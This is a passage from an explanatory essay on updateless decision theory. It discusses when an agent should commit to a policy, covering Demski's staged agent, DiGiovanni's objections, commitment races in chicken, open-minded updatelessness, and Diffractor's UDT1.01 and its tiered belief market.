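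The early stage of Demski's agent slowly grows and would eventually find the proof too, so "forever" is too strong here. With f(n) = log₂ n, however, finding it could take an extremely long time.

Wyeth would instead have the agent modify itself by choosing policies with evidential decision theory, using everything it knows at the time, including every mathematical fact it has learned. Such an agent commits in advance to taking only the opaque box if it can see Newcomb's problem coming, and Wyeth thinks one can't reasonably ask for more. But it might start modifying itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. It might also go through a series of ever stranger modifications and end with a policy that nobody understands. Wyeth admits that the scheme feels "heuristic and ramshackle".

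This proposal would prevent the mistake in the example, provided the agent hadn't already turned itself into one that ignores proofs. The timing problem would remain, because in Agent Simulates Predictor the agent would still need a reason to consider its policy before computing the prediction.

### What an earlier self can bind

Anthony DiGiovanni questions whether an agent has any obligation to be consistent with its earlier self. DiGiovanni builds on Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*, which holds that, when judging rationality, the relation between a person at two different times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. The earlier and later selves have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. If their decisions together lose money, they have failed to coordinate, but the later self need not have been irrational. Hedden's thesis also conflicts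 with the standard rule for updating beliefs, so it gives no special support to the ordinary updating agent.

DiGiovanni applies this view to Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. If the earlier self can really bind the later one to take one box, it should do so, and it can see why without an updateless theory. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later self, which can see both the million and the thousand and, from its point of view, achieves nothing by leaving the thousand behind. DiGiovanni argues that when people do act on earlier intentions, it is usually because nothing relevant has changed in between or because the later self has reasons of its own. For example, someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym still has the goal of being fit when they get there.

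The same disagreement arises over Parfit's hitchhiker. In Diffractor's version, a predictor finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a ride only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $10,000 back in town. The traveller would gladly rig a bomb to blow off an arm if they didn't pay. Joe Carlsmith asks why the traveller shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the traveller's mother, who finds her child safe in town, shouldn't burn $5 when a harmless driver demands it. She values her child's life as much as the child does, but burning the money would do nothing to save it.

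This is a strong objection to people who believe a firm intention is enough, because they may leave the thousand behind without ever having been predictable. It is weaker against a program like Demski's, in which the later stage only feeds its beliefs to a policy the early stage has chosen. The later stage cannot reconsider, so the early stage binds it.

DiGiovanni raises a different doubt, about commitments that no earlier self could have made. An agent that plants flowers because its creator would otherwise not have run it is acting for an earlier self that was unsure whether it would exist, but no such self ever existed. DiGiovanni grants that an agent might benefit from convincing itself that updatelessness is rational, but expects that benefit to end in cases like this one.

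### Learning without harm

Supporters of updatelessness reply that their theory is what protects an agent from being harmed by information. An updateless agent never has to avoid learning something, because it will respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, it can look into the opaque box and still take only that box.

Diffractor gives an example from the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which each player has a secret role. Scott Garrabrant refuses to answer any question about which team he is on. If he answered, he would have to lie as a werewolf and could give himself away, and refusing only as a werewolf would also reveal his role. He can safely look at his card because what he sees doesn't change his policy. Information can harm a player with a fixed policy like this only if somebody penalizes him for looking, whatever he does next.

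The reply is right that learning doesn't harm an agent with a good policy. But the agent chooses its policy using its early beliefs, and the policy determines in advance which actions may depend on which information. If several agents each choose a policy using their own early beliefs, the policies may conflict.

The game of chicken shows how two agents can each have a reason to commit early and both do badly as a result. Two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 10 and the other gains 10. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if neither does, each loses 100. A driver who waits to see what the other has decided will swerve if the other has committed to driving straight, and will lose 10. If the other driver swerves with probability p, committing first is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is better than −10 when p is above about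 82%. Suppose both drivers start out 90% sure that the other will swerve. Each commits, expecting to lose only 1 on average, and each loses 100. Either could have avoided the crash by learning more about the other before committing.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin warn that such races to commit could push agents into adopting a policy before they have thought of some relevant possibilities. They propose that an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, and then reconsider its plan using the revised prior. Learning how a coin landed doesn't count as becoming aware of a new possibility, so the agent would still pay in counterfactual mugging.

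*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues for this idea, starting with a counterfactual mugging that the predictor repeats without tossing the coin again. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 per round if the predictor would also repeat her $10,000 payment on tails. An updateless agent that saw heads pays $100 each round, so after 1,000 rounds it has paid $100,000.

The approach of Macé and colleagues helps an agent that has overlooked a possibility more than one that has considered it and misjudged it. The agent with the 2% belief had considered the mathematical claim from the start, so proving it false would not make the agent aware of anything new.

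### Letting an even earlier stage decide

Demski's method requires choosing a function f, which sets how long the agent reasons before it selects a policy. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Richard Ngo asked whether adding an earlier stage could help. The agent would run its logical inductor to step f(f(n)) and use its beliefs at that step to decide how to use its beliefs at step f(n). It would then use its beliefs at step f(n) to decide how to use those at step n. With f(n) = log₂ n and n = 1,048,576, the three stages would be at about step 4, at step 20 and at step 1,048,576.

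Demski answered that he would rather find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent may give control of its actions to beings that humans don't think exist if it ignores too much of what it knows, and it may miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in a multiverse who reason as it does if it ignores too little.

Martín Soto, who had tried adding stages himself, replied in the same discussion that they do not remove the trade-off. Each extra stage protects more against learning the wrong thing too soon, but also gives more power to a very early stage that will make worse decisions. It is still unclear how fast f should grow.

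Soto's argument applies to any rule for deciding which information to use. If the rule takes the information into account, the information has already influenced the agent; otherwise, the rule depends entirely on early beliefs. The agent could know exactly what to ignore only if it had already thought about everything, which defeats the purpose, or had been lucky in its initial beliefs. The regress of deliberation arises because thinking about how to think takes computation. Soto's problem would remain even with unlimited computation, because it depends on the order in which the agent learns and decides.

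This is a convincing argument against a rule that works for every agent in every environment, but a rule could still work well for the beliefs and predictors an agent is likely to have. Soto draws the same conclusion and recommends studying human priors and the situations that arise in practice instead of looking for a general proof.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler remedy in the comments on Demski's post. The agent could look for muggings and predictors at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that a logical inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognize these problems. Armstrong also suggested that the agent commit to ignoring the coin's result. Demski accepted this for the coin but doubted that all information can be sorted into things to ignore and things to use. A policy can specify a different response to each piece of information, including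 ignoring it.

### When waiting is better

In UDT1.01, Diffractor tries to make the timing depend on what the agent's decision affects. Diffractor first distinguishes two kinds of observation, meaning anything the agent learns that can change its action. A *plannable* observation, such as rain outside the window, is one the agent could have listed in advance along with a response. An *unplanned* observation is one for which the agent could not or did not prepare a response. Unplanned observations include estimates the agent calculates while choosing its policy, such as the chance of rain. In Demski's method, the market prices at step f(n) are unplanned observations, because the agent uses them to choose the policy and has no earlier policy for responding to them.

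Adding entries for these estimates would make the agent's table enormous and require further unplanned estimates. Suppose the agent receives one of two observations at each of 20 steps, which gives it about a million histories to plan for. If it could also end each step in any of 1,000 states of belief, it would have about 10^66 histories to plan for.

An agent therefore needs a way to use conclusions it hasn't planned for. At the least, it should never do worse than if it had committed itself to an action and ignored all its later thinking. In ordinary cases, waiting passes this test. Let E_now be the agent's present estimates and E_later the estimates it will have after more thought. Then

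E_now[max over a of E_later(a)] ≥ max over a of E_now[E_later(a)] = max over a of E_now(a)

The left side is what the agent expects to get if it thinks first and then takes the action that looks best. The right side is the value of the action that looks best now. The inequality has the same form as Good's, with later estimates in place of the input. The equality depends on Skyrms's condition that present estimates match the expected value of later ones. Logical inductors meet this condition in the long run.

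The comparison assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than choosing the same action later. This assumption fails against a weak opponent who can see the agent's current commitments but cannot work out what the agent will decide after more thought. The predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is one example.

A more capable predictor gives the agent less reason to choose early. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor can foresee a later decision just as well, the agent can think for as long as it likes and still get the million by taking one box, provided that it doesn't treat the prediction as fixed. The need to choose early thus comes largely from predictors who can follow only short reasoning. An agent also has reason to commit itself, even if nobody is predicting it, when it expects, as Ulysses did, that its later estimates will be wrong in a predictable way.

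### Which earlier beliefs to follow

Under UDT1.01, the agent can keep thinking, and it consults its past beliefs only about certain effects of its decision. Diffractor distinguishes three kinds of effect. *Causal* effects change the future. *Retrocausal* effects reach into the past because somebody predicted the decision. *Acausal* effects occur in courses of events that the agent is not in, because somebody considered what the agent would do if things had gone differently. UDT1.01 uses different beliefs for each kind.

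| Effect of the decision | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Taking an umbrella | Its own present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Paying the driver after the ride out of the desert | Those of the stranded self, before the driver decided |
| Acausal | Paying $100 in counterfactual mugging after heads | Those of the latest self that did not know how the coin would land |

For the last two, the agent looks for its most recent past self that could still have committed it and had not yet seen the effects. A later self would know that the ride had already happened and see no reason to pay for it, while an earlier one would prefer to gather information and commit later. The agent can't consult its future self, whose beliefs it doesn't have yet. It also can't consult a self from a course of events that never happened, because that self had no power to bind it, and there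 may be no fact about what it would have believed if the digits of pi were different.

UDT1.01 also corrects for cases in which the earlier self expected the later self to misjudge things, for instance by forgetting that early commitments have a special power.

An agent can update on what it sees and still consider the other possibilities if it remembers how likely its present situation was and what it would have received in the others. After heads in the original counterfactual mugging, it remembers that heads had a probability of one half and that a payer would have gained $10,000 on tails. It therefore assigns paying and refusing the same values as it would have before the toss, and so makes the same choice.

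The agent uses both its present and past beliefs in the calculation, so it can abandon an earlier commitment. Suppose it learns after the toss that it needs its last $100 for medicine worth $50,000 to it. According to its earlier beliefs, heads and tails were equally likely, and paying gains $10,000 on tails. But paying would now lose it $50,000, so it refuses. Demski's agent could do the same only if its early stage had chosen a policy that allows for such surprises.

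UDT1.01 answers the question of timing better than a single stopping point does, because the agent returns to early beliefs only where somebody may have responded to its decision. It assumes that the total effect of such responses is limited, so that ordinary consequences usually determine the agent's choice. The argument for UDT1.01 needs other strong assumptions too, and outsiders can't yet check all of it. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index lists only the first five.

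### Asking an earlier self new questions

To follow its earlier beliefs, an agent needs to know what its earlier self would have believed about situations it never considered. Diffractor therefore wants early beliefs in the form of a program that can answer new questions. But answering them takes computation, and if the program does too much, the "early" beliefs will contain knowledge that the earlier self didn't have.

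Diffractor's solution is to let the earlier self think for a time proportional to the length of the question. If somebody needs a day to understand a situation, a week to decide what to do seems fair. If the question is about the trillionth digit of pi, the earlier self gets only enough time to read a 13-digit number a few times, so it stays uncertain and pays in a counterfactual mugging on that digit. If the predictor asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self sees the answer at once and refuses. A predictor could also try to pass off an easy question as a hard one by naming the billionth digit as "1 + 1 + 1 ..." for months. By the time she finished, the agent would have computed the digit and would keep its money.

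This gives "early" a definite meaning without a function chosen by hand, at least for questions about single facts. A commenter on Diffractor's post thought that what matters is whether the agent trusts that the predictor had not worked out the digit beforehand and would really have paid, not how difficult the computation is. A predictor who already knew that the digit was even would risk nothing by promising money for an odd one.

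A standard logical inductor can't answer questions in this way. When its traders bet on one statement, they may look at the price of any other, so the market has to set all its prices together. The market also trades too few statements. The number of questions a later self might ask about the effect of each action in each situation doubles with every further step, while the number of statements traded grows much more slowly. To make sure no trader overspent, the market would have to track each trader's bets on all those questions.

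Diffractor gets past this obstacle with a market arranged like a hotel with infinitely many floors, where statements of length n are on floor n. Traders carry their money upwards and bet as they go. When they bet on a statement, they can see only prices on the same floor or below, from that day or earlier. Computing one price therefore requires computing only finitely many others, and traders can spend only the money they have brought with them.

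But Diffractor still could not connect this market to UDT1.01. The argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 relies on traders who exploit any mismatch between the agent's current expected utility and the expected utility it foresees later. To find such a mismatch, the traders have to compare a short statement with longer ones, which requires looking at higher floors, and the hotel's rules don't let them do that.

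A trader can also push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent if nobody bets against it. Market prices might then wrongly indicate that the agent's actions in a great many situations had large effects on its earlier self. The agent would lock in bad decisions, and the trader responsible would lose almost nothing. Diffractor thinks an auction could prevent this by making traders stake a lot of money on such claims, but has not worked out how to run one.

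Beliefs about very long statements will be poor in any case. Traders who bet on them wait a long time to get their money back, so on a typical day few have money to correct those prices. Diffractor is confident that, for any constant c, the market can eventually price statements of length up to c × n well on day n, and probably somewhat longer ones. An agent in the very distant future should therefore ignore what its earliest selves believed about its situation and consult a more recent self.
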